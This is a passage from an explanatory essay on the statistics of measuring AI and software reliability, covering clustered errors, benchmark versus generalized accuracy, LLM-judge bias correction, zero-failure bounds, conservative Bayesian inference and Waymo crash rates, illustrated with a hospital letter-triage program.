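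Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply weights at several levels, for example to Python within coding and to coding within everything a language model does. They also replace the single Bayesian prior with a range of priors, which gives a range of estimates. Suppose one expert's experience of typed letters is equivalent to seeing 5 misses in 500, and another's to seeing 1 in 500. Adding the test's 2 misses in 500 gives estimates of 0.7% for the first expert and 0.3% for the second. Reporting both shows that the test was too small to settle their disagreement. When the weights are uncertain, an assessor can similarly try every profile that fits what the hospital knows.

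### Cases that come in groups

The intervals so far also assume that every letter is a separate piece of evidence. Letters from the same practice tend to be alike, because doctors there share templates and habits. If the program misreads a template, it may miss several letters for the same reason.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intraclass correlation, written *ρ*. It is 0 if outcomes within a practice are no more alike than outcomes across practices, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* letters from each practice, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) grows by a factor called the design effect:

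1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose the hospital's 1,000 letters came from 50 practices, with 20 letters each, and *ρ* is 0.05. The design effect is 1.95, so the effective sample size is about 513 letters. The Wilson interval widens from 0.7–2.1% to about 0.6–2.6%. Taking 5 letters from each of 200 practices would have given an effective sample size of about 833 for the same amount of work.

This calculation treats the 50 practices as a sample from a much larger number. If the hospital serves only 60 practices of similar size, the test has covered most of them, and the effective sample is about 900. If it serves just those 50, grouping does not reduce the effective sample, because the test has covered every practice.

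A language model's results on related problems can be correlated far more strongly than 0.05. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same template in a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

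Miller recommends the usual remedy, the clustered standard error. Its calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the average. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

This remedy needs many groups because it estimates how much they differ by comparing them. Qiu tested a similar method that repeatedly resamples whole groups. With tasks from two repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Qiu also estimated *ρ* from earlier tests and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. For single-attempt scores, these wider intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.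 The hospital could do the same if it had an earlier program's results on letters from many practices.

Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also failed in small simulated tests, and that only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage. They simulated the data from the same model that the Bayesian analysis assumed, so it may perform worse on real tests.

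### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

Whether grouping matters depends on whether the hospital cares about only these 50 practices or about practices in general. Similarly, it might care about only the letters in the test or about letters in general. This distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which America's National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The paper defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all the questions of that kind it might have included. The hospital needs generalized accuracy because its future patients are not in the test.

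Benchmark accuracy and accuracy on new letters have different margins of error. For example, an imaginary consistent program always misses the same 12 test letters, while an erratic one misses each of 24 letters half the time, so it also averages 12 misses. One run gives the consistent program's benchmark accuracy exactly, since another run would give the same result. The erratic program's count would typically change by two or three letters between runs. But when a single run is used to estimate accuracy on new letters, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points for both programs.

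Miller gives the formula behind this. If each of *n* questions is run *K* times, the variance of the average score is

(*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *B* is the variance between questions, which arises because some are harder than others, and *W* is the variance within a question, which arises because the system answers it differently on different runs. For the erratic program *B* and *W* are about equal, so many reruns would cut the standard error from 0.34 points to 0.24. For the consistent program *W* is zero and reruns achieve nothing.

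The assessor has to average the runs for each letter before computing the standard error. Counting five runs on 1,000 letters as 5,000 tests would make the interval too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers steadier, because that changes the system under test. In one of Miller's examples, lowering the temperature raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

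Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, evaluators often report a plain average and its standard error without making clear whether they mean benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which covers all questions of that kind. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the usual interval was valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it included uncertainty from the choice of questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that one is better at questions of that kind.

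NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, a model with ability *a* answers a question of difficulty *d* correctly with probability *p*, where

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

The analysis estimates each model's ability and treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution whose spread it also estimates. Averaging *p* over that distribution gives the generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, this method produced nearly the same estimates as plain averages but narrower intervals.

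The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution of difficulties. These can be partly checked against the data, but the hospital could check very little with only 12 misses. Mixed models seem more useful for benchmarks on which many systems make many errors than for a single system that rarely fails.

They also help assessors understand a benchmark. The 22 models scored lower on GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions than on its physics and biology ones, and the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models would get wrong. In another benchmark, the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their answers to each penguin question were more consistent across reruns, but the penguin questions varied more in difficulty. Reruns would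 therefore narrow the interval more for the logic task.

### Comparing two programs

Suppose a rival program misses 20 of the same 1,000 letters, including 10 of the 12 that the hospital's program misses. If the hospital treats the results as separate tests, the difference is 0.8 percentage points with an interval from −0.3 to 1.9, so the programs might be equally good. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each letter instead, so that letters that are hard for both programs cancel out. The interval then runs from 0.1 to 1.5 points, which favours the hospital's program.

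Those intervals use a normal approximation, and the programs differ on only 12 letters, so an exact calculation is safer. If the programs were equally good, each of the 12 letters would be equally likely to favour either program, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence that the programs differ in accuracy. For language-model benchmarks generally, Miller gives an example in which detecting a three-point difference four times out of five takes about 970 independent questions.

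### Errors that the interval leaves out

All these intervals assume that the answer key is right. Suppose the panel wrongly labelled 5 routine letters as urgent, and the program correctly marked them routine. The test counts them as misses, but the program actually missed 7 of 995 urgent letters, or 0.7%. Errors in 0.5% of the labels produced over 40% of the recorded misses. The more reliable a program is, the more its measured failure rate depends on mistakes in the key.

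Rereading the 12 misses can only lower their number, so the panel should also reread a sample of the letters that both it and the program considered routine. The panel read about 9,000 routine letters to find the 1,000 urgent ones. If it and the program both missed 9 urgent letters among those 9,000, the program missed 21 urgent letters out of 1,009, or 2.1%.

Wrong answer keys occur in well-known AI benchmarks too. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports grading errors in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer-service tasks. An agent that solved a task and was confident it had could look overconfident because the key was wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known errors, nearly every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved.

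The referral program is easy to grade because it marks each letter either urgent or routine. If it also summarized each letter, someone would have to judge whether the summaries were accurate, and evaluators often give that job to another language model. Suppose 1.2% of summaries are wrong, and the judge rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the good ones. It will reject about 2.1% of all summaries, well above the true error rate, because there are so many good summaries that rejecting 1% of them adds about one percentage point.

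*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects this bias by having people label some of the same answers, which shows how often the judge is wrong in each direction. The corrected failure rate is

(*r* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*)

where *r* is the share of all summaries that the judge rejects, *e* the share of good ones it rejects, and *s* the share of bad ones it catches. The numbers above give 1.2%, as they should. But if the hospital had put *e* at 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be only 0.64%. Measuring *e* to within half a point takes about 1,500 good summaries that people have checked. At that price, the doctors might as well judge the 1,000 test summaries themselves. A language-model judge is better value when failures are common or when the same judge can serve for many tests.

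A judge used for many tests may also be more lenient towards one model's style than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore says evaluators should justify applying the same correction to different models, and warns that a small remaining bias can put the wrong model ahead when two are nearly level. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) finds that averaging over more questions, wordings and reruns reduces random variation, but not the effect of choosing a particular scoring method. It recommends trying other methods and reporting how much the result changes.

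The interval also does not account for contamination, which occurs when test cases appear in the system's training data. The referral program was trained on the hospital's past letters. If those included 300 of the test letters and the program missed none of them, it missed 12 of the 700 new letters, or 1.7%. The hospital can avoid this by testing on letters that arrived after training ended. It should also exclude patients who appear in the training data, since two letters about the same patient may be nearly identical.

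Public benchmarks are more exposed because developers train language models on much of the internet. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced a testing service that runs models on datasets their developers can't see, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

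A test can also become contaminated without any training. If the hospital tries ten versions of the program's instructions on the same 1,000 letters and reports the best result, that result is partly luck. If each version misses 1.2% of letters on average, and their misses are unrelated, the best of the ten would miss about 7 letters rather than the expected 12. The Network calls reusing test cases this way one of the most common and consequential mistakes in preparing models for a test. It tells evaluators to adjust instructions and settings on one set of cases and keep another set for the final result.

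### Reporting the result

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, which it introduced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, treats analysis and reporting as a stage of its own. For the referral program, the hospital can add a short note to the claim it has already written:

The 95% exact interval for the 1.2% miss rate is 0.6% to 2.1%. All the test letters arrived after training ended, and we ran the program once on each. We fixed the scoring rule beforehand and did not use these letters to choose any settings. The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of letters, and it treats letters from the same practice as independent. It does not account for mistakes by the panel, which has reread the 12 misses but not the letters it judged routine.

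## Showing that serious failures are rare

The hospital's program misses about one urgent letter in 80, so a test on 1,000 letters was enough to estimate that rate. The misses that matter most may be far rarer. Suppose the hospital calls a miss serious if the letter describes a condition that could kill or disable the patient within days, and none of the 12 misses in the test was serious. The observed rate of serious misses is then zero, but the true rate may be higher, so the hospital needs an upper limit on it.

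### What a test without failures can show

If each urgent letter has a chance *p* of producing a serious failure, and the letters are independent, the chance of getting through *n* letters without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that would make such a clean test only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For a large test, this limit is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 letters, the limit is 0.3%. The hospital receives about 5,200 urgent letters a year, so finding no serious failures in the test is compatible with as many as 15 a year.

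To show with 95% confidence that serious failures happen on fewer than one urgent letter in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 urgent letters without a serious failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 46,000 for 99% confidence. At 100 urgent letters a week, 30,000 would take nearly six years to arrive, and the panel would have to read 300,000 letters to find that many urgent ones.

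A single failure makes the test much longer. The limit is then the value of *p* at which one failure or none would be 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Failures in the test | Demands needed to show fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The assessor should choose a row before the test starts. If the hospital plans for 30,000 letters and extends the test to 47,400 only if it sees one failure, a program with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 letters has a 7.6% chance of passing, rather than 5%.

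To have a good chance of passing, a program also has to be much better than required. If it fails on average once in 20,000 letters, which is twice as good as required, it has only a 22% chance of handling 30,000 letters without a failure. If it is ten times as good as required, the chance is 74%.

Ladkin and Littlewood warn that the bound holds only if the test inputs match future ones exactly and the testers detect every failure. If the panel overlooked one serious failure among 30,000 letters, the real limit would be 1.6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. As an example of a hidden condition, they describe software whose developer assured assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Years of running without failure under a good signal would not have revealed the problem.

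### One failure in a billion missions

Some requirements are far stricter than one in 10,000. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight computer that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour mission. A computer that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails. They calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure:

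| Computers on test | Average wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures are too low for a convincing test, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. A test with no failures would have to run three times as long to give 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli remark that such computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

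Such a strict requirement makes sense for a large fleet, which flies many hours in total. Littlewood and Strigini mention that, at a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

### Why finding and fixing faults is not enough

Testing usually improves a program as well as measuring its reliability, because engineers fix the faults they find. Reliability growth models use the record of failures and fixes to predict how reliable the latest version is. If these models worked at very high levels of reliability, engineers could claim a low failure rate without testing the final version for a million years.

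Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. On average, each fix cut its failure probability to about a quarter of what it had been. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the requirement it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after engineers removed 23 bugs.

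The last bugs hardly ever cause a failure, so testers hardly ever see them. Finding the 23rd bug would take about 10¹⁴ tests on average, which is 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds at levels where nobody has observed it.

Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so those that remain are harder to find and less worth fixing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

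Most of these models do not account for fixes that introduce new faults. This makes them even less suitable for learned programs, because retraining has side effects.

### What a clean record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence an observer should take from a long run without failures. Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate *λ*, so that its chance of surviving for a time *t* is exp(−*λt*). The observer knows nothing about the system and treats every value of *λ* as equally likely. After the system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, Bayes' rule gives each value of *λ* a weight of *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀). Averaging the chance of survival over these weights gives

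∫ exp(−*λt*) × *t*₀ exp(−*λt*₀) d*λ* = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

where the integral runs over all positive rates. If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. An observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure should therefore give even odds on another 1,000, and only one chance in 11 on another 10,000. Even odds of surviving a billion hours would require a billion hours of clean running. The same reasoning gives the hospital roughly even odds of getting through its next 1,000 urgent letters, or ten weeks, without a serious failure.

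Littlewood and Strigini admit that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, since any observer knows something about the system beforehand. They therefore calculated what an observer would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterwards that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the observer had to start with a 46% belief that it would last that long, so almost all of the final confidence was there before the test.

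Such a belief would need good evidence of its own, and a developer's track record is one obvious source. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next system is not reliable enough. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It further assumes that the earlier systems are known to have met the requirement, which is hard to establish if the requirement is one failure in a billion hours.

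Earlier use of the same system is more direct evidence, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a cautious way to count it when the setting has changed. Software lacks the continuity that lets bridge builders gain confidence in a bridge by making it stronger than necessary.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

A Bayesian analysis normally needs a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible range of failure rates. An assessor who draws a smooth curve as the prior is making many claims without evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, which a group including Bishop and Littlewood introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analysis then uses the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

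Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give an example in which an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, but makes no claim about the failure rate in the remaining 20% of cases. Before any testing, the most pessimistic prior consistent with this belief assigns 80% probability to a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000 and 20% probability to certain failure. The chance of failure on the first demand could therefore be just over 20%.

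Now suppose the system handles 1,000 demands without failing. A system that always fails could not have done that, so the worst case now assigns the 20% to a different failure probability. A very low probability would do little harm, and a high one would make a run without failures unlikely. The worst value is about 1.1 in 1,000, which gives a one-in-three chance of completing all 1,000 demands without a failure.

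Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by the chance of the observed result. The 80% becomes 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, and the 20% becomes 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these are about 92.2% and 7.8%. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

0.922 × 0.00001 + 0.078 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.000095

or about one in 10,000. An assessor who treated every failure probability as equally likely would have put it at about one in 1,000, so the 80% belief is worth roughly a factor of ten. The result is weaker than the one from 30,000 clean tests, which gives 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below one in 10,000. Here, one in 10,000 is an average over what the assessor believes.

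Claiming a lower failure rate would barely reduce the worst case. If the assessor were 80% confident in a rate of one failure in a billion demands, the worst case would fall only from 9.5 to about 8.5 in 100,000. With 99% confidence in the original claim, it would fall to about 1.4 in 100,000. Safety engineers who want to reduce the risk in early use should therefore spend more effort on checking their argument than on trying to claim a lower failure rate.

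A single failure would invalidate this argument. The stated belief allows the full 80% to be assigned to a faultless program, which a failure rules out. That leaves the 20%, about which the assessor has no opinion, so the worst case is again a system that almost always fails. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the assessor can avoid this with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect. The hospital should find that easy, since nobody thinks a learned program is perfect.

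Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a smooth prior can overstate a system's reliability. They calculated how many demands it would take to justify a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. If every failure probability was equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure were enough, or 9,229 in total if one failed. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gave to three broad ranges, and used the worst-case prior consistent with them. The requirements rose to 46,861 and 52,320 demands. The extra demands make up for dropping the smooth prior's assumptions about how probability is distributed within each range.

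### When tests are not separate evidence

These calculations still assume that each test gives independent evidence. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) drops that assumption by including the chance that a test fails if the previous one failed. The tests are independent if this chance equals the ordinary failure probability. If it is 100%, every test has the same outcome as the first, so further tests add no evidence. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands would then have just under a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

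Real tests can be much like this. The test cases may all be too easy, or a mistake in the scoring may hide every failure. If someone had accidentally built the hospital's test from letters that the program already marked correctly, the program would pass 30,000 of them.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also from 2022, Salako and Zhao show that a long run of tests without a failure can reduce confidence in a system. Their assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 100,000, but has some doubt about whether the tests are independent. As the system passes more tests, confidence that it fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000 rises at first and later falls. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has only about one chance in 22,000 of passing a million independent tests, whereas tests that hide failures would produce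 that result almost every time, so a million passes are stronger evidence that the tests are faulty than that the system is reliable.

Confidence doesn't fall if there is some chance that the system is faultless, since a faultless system can also pass any number of tests. But more testing can't show whether the system passes because it is faultless or because the tests are correlated in this way. If the initial probability is 70% that the system is faultless and 5% that the tests are correlated, confidence levels off at about 93% in the worst case.

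An assessor has to reduce this doubt by examining the test itself. The hospital could add some deliberately mismarked letters to the results and see whether its scoring catches them. It could also give the test to a program it knows to be poor, which should fail.

### Why backup versions fail together

If one program can't be reliable enough, several together might be. Hardware engineers often run three components side by side and follow the majority, so that one breakdown does no harm. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write their own versions of a program from the same specification.

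Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail on one input in a million. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is about three in a trillion (10¹²). At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

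One reason that separately developed versions of a program fail on the same inputs is that people make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give another, which applies even if the teams have nothing in common. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is probably hard, and the other version is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose that two referral programs each miss 12% of the hardest tenth of urgent letters and none of the rest, so each misses 1.2% overall. If their failures were independent across all letters, both would miss the same letter about 1.4 times in 10,000. But if their failures are independent only among the hard letters, both miss 1.44% of those, which is about 14 in 10,000 of all letters. In general, if *d* is the chance that a version fails on a given input, the chance that two versions both fail is the variance of *d* plus the square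 of its average.

The hospital has already seen such an overlap. Its program missed 12 test letters and the rival program missed 20. If their errors were independent, both programs would be expected to miss the same letter about 0.25 times on average, but they both missed the same 10 letters. Learned programs may be especially likely to share errors if they train on the same letters, because they can learn the same mistakes from the labels.

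Testing can't easily establish that versions fail independently at very high levels of reliability. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the system's failure rate at about three failures in ten billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low.

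Several versions can still be better than one. Daniels and Tudor report that Hatton reanalysed Knight and Leveson's data in 1997 and found that a majority vote among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than if the versions failed independently. Daniels and Tudor also point out that separate teams can't protect against a mistake in the specification they all work from.

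### Driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in 2016. Salako and Zhao report that the calculation used the American traffic death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers by this measure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. If there were one death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

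*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. The road miles were less than a tenth of the number required by Kalra and Paddock's bound, and the simulated miles were more than 36 times that number. Whether Waymo had driven enough to meet the bound therefore depends on whether simulated miles count.

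### Simulation and the most dangerous cases

Computers have become fast enough to run tests that were impossible in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this makes very long tests feasible for some systems, but say other doubts then matter more. The assessor must trust the equipment that generates the tests and the method that decides whether each answer is right, because more tests won't help if either is wrong.

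Butler and Finelli had already found that very high reliability can be tested in a slow system. If a computer receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the one-in-a-billion requirement is only 16 days. But they warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The hospital has this problem because its program could probably read 30,000 letters in a day, but the doctors could not check that many.

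Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by weighting rare dangers much as the hospital weighted scanned letters. Testers run a dangerous situation more often than it occurs in real use and count each failure in it as *f*/*g* failures, where *f* is the situation's probability in real use and *g* is its probability in the test. Suppose a cyclist rides out from behind a parked lorry once in every 100,000 miles. A car would meet 30,000 such cyclists in three billion miles of driving, and testers can simulate that many encounters. If the car hits the cyclist in 30 of them, this kind of encounter causes about one collision in 100 million miles.

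The method depends heavily on knowing how common each danger is. If cyclists emerge like this once in every 20,000 miles, the true collision rate is five times higher. Such methods also typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or a complete prior, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026). Checking a simulated cyclist against real ones is difficult when real encounters are rare. A danger that nobody has thought of gets no extra tests.

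Concentrating on dangerous cases works better for the hospital because it has defined serious failures by what the letter says. Only letters describing a condition that could kill or disable within days can produce one. If these make up 5% of urgent letters, one serious failure in 10,000 urgent letters is the same as one in 500 dangerous letters, so about 1,500 tests with no serious failures would be enough instead of 30,000. One hospital would still wait nearly six years for 1,500 such letters, but it could collect them from other hospitals if family doctors there write in much the same way.

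### Proof

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini gave two reasons for caution about replacing this testing with a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proof can contain a mistake, and the formal description it relies on may differ from the real program and its surroundings. They expected better techniques to reduce the first problem but not the second. By 2011 engineers had much more experience of formal methods, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

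Proof is most useful for small programs with precise specifications. It could strengthen an assessor's belief that a simple reactor shutdown program has no faults, and the assessor can use that belief in conservative Bayesian inference. Proof can't do the same for the referral program's main task, because nobody has formally defined what makes a letter urgent.

Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who think that assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-delusion, and others who argue that software should be certified by its development process alone because a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours cannot be proved. They reply that these groups disagree about which practices make accidents less frequent, so the dispute is about probabilities. This seems right. Refusing to give a number does not remove the uncertainty, although an honest assessor may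 have to report a much higher probability of failure than the requirement allows.

### Asking less of the software

Designers can also arrange a system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. The Sizewell B power station needed a protection system that failed no more than once in ten million demands. The target was one in 1,000 for its software-based part and one in 10,000 for a separate hardwired part. Multiplying these gives one in ten million, but only if the two parts fail independently. Independence is more plausible for parts that use different technologies than for two programs, but it isn't guaranteed.

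Modest claims are also useful when arguing that a single system is safe. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but that the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who can't tell which kind of new model they are on faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Strigini therefore recommends adding a backup claim, a weaker limit that should hold even if the main claim is wrong. If engineers could show that even the bad models had no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the passenger's risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

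What an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available. A few lines of code in a reactor, for example, are easier to assess than a national air traffic control network. The figure of one in 10,000 in the examples above is therefore not a general limit. Littlewood and Strigini say that readers have often attributed such a limit to them, but that they never proposed one.

The hospital could also accept a higher failure rate from its program if a nurse checked the program's work. The hospital's test supports a limit of about three serious failures in 1,000 urgent letters. If a nurse read every letter that the program marked routine and caught 97% of the serious misses, the limit for the program and nurse together would be about one in 11,000. But the hospital would have to measure the nurse's catch rate on letters that the program gets wrong, because those letters are probably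 harder for nurses too.

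## Measuring reliability from records of real use

Once the hospital starts using its program, each week's letters add evidence about how well it works. These letters represent the operational profile because they come from actual use. To calculate a failure rate from the records, an assessor needs a fixed definition of failure, complete reporting, and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use in letters, hours or miles.

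Suppose staff report 10 missed urgent letters in the first six months. About 2,600 urgent letters arrived in that time, so at the test's miss rate of 1.2%, the program would have missed about 31. Either the program is doing better than it did in the test, or staff noticed only a third of its misses. The second explanation is quite likely, since nobody rereads the routine pile. The panel could reread a random sample of that pile, but only about one letter in 750 would be a miss, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about four misses.

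Driverless cars are the most complete public example of measuring reliability from real use. Serious crashes are hard to overlook, the cars log their own mileage, and since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order.

### Three crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It says they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. The unrounded figure is 94.8%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had 3.

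If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate per mile, the number in a given distance follows the Poisson distribution. When the average is *μ*, the chance of exactly *k* crashes is

*μ*ᵏ × e^(−*μ*) / *k*!

The exact interval is calculated like the one for the hospital's 12 misses, but with the Poisson distribution instead of the binomial. The table compares serious crashes with all injury crashes and does not account for uncertainty in the human figures.

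| Event | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | 95% interval for Waymo's average | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 157 to 212 | 79% to 85% |

For Waymo's cars, the interval for serious crashes runs from one every 31 million miles to one every 440 million, a 14-fold range. Even the higher crash rate is far below the human benchmark, so chance can't explain the difference, but the true reduction could be more or less than 95%.

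With so few events, one or two more would change the result noticeably. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time. If two unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 91%, with an interval from 80% to 97%. The results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two there. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

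The headline figure can also improve without any change in the cars. Waymo had reported a 92% reduction after 170.7 million miles, in December 2025, which also implies three crashes. The reduction rose to 95% because the fleet drove another 100 million miles and the count stayed at three. According to release notes from Waymo (2025), its website began emphasising the most severe outcomes in June 2025. These outcomes matter most to the public but give the least precise estimates.

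### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers spent much of their effort deciding which reports to count.

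The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all companies. Many were duplicates because, for example, Cruise and its owner General Motors both had to report each of Cruise's crashes. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that were not on public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, leaving 736.

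Most of these incidents were still too minor to compare with police records of human crashes, so the researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities (95% interval 60% to 75%).

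Their counts also show how much depends on the definition of the event:

| Which of Waymo's driverless incidents count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that remained after the exclusions | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
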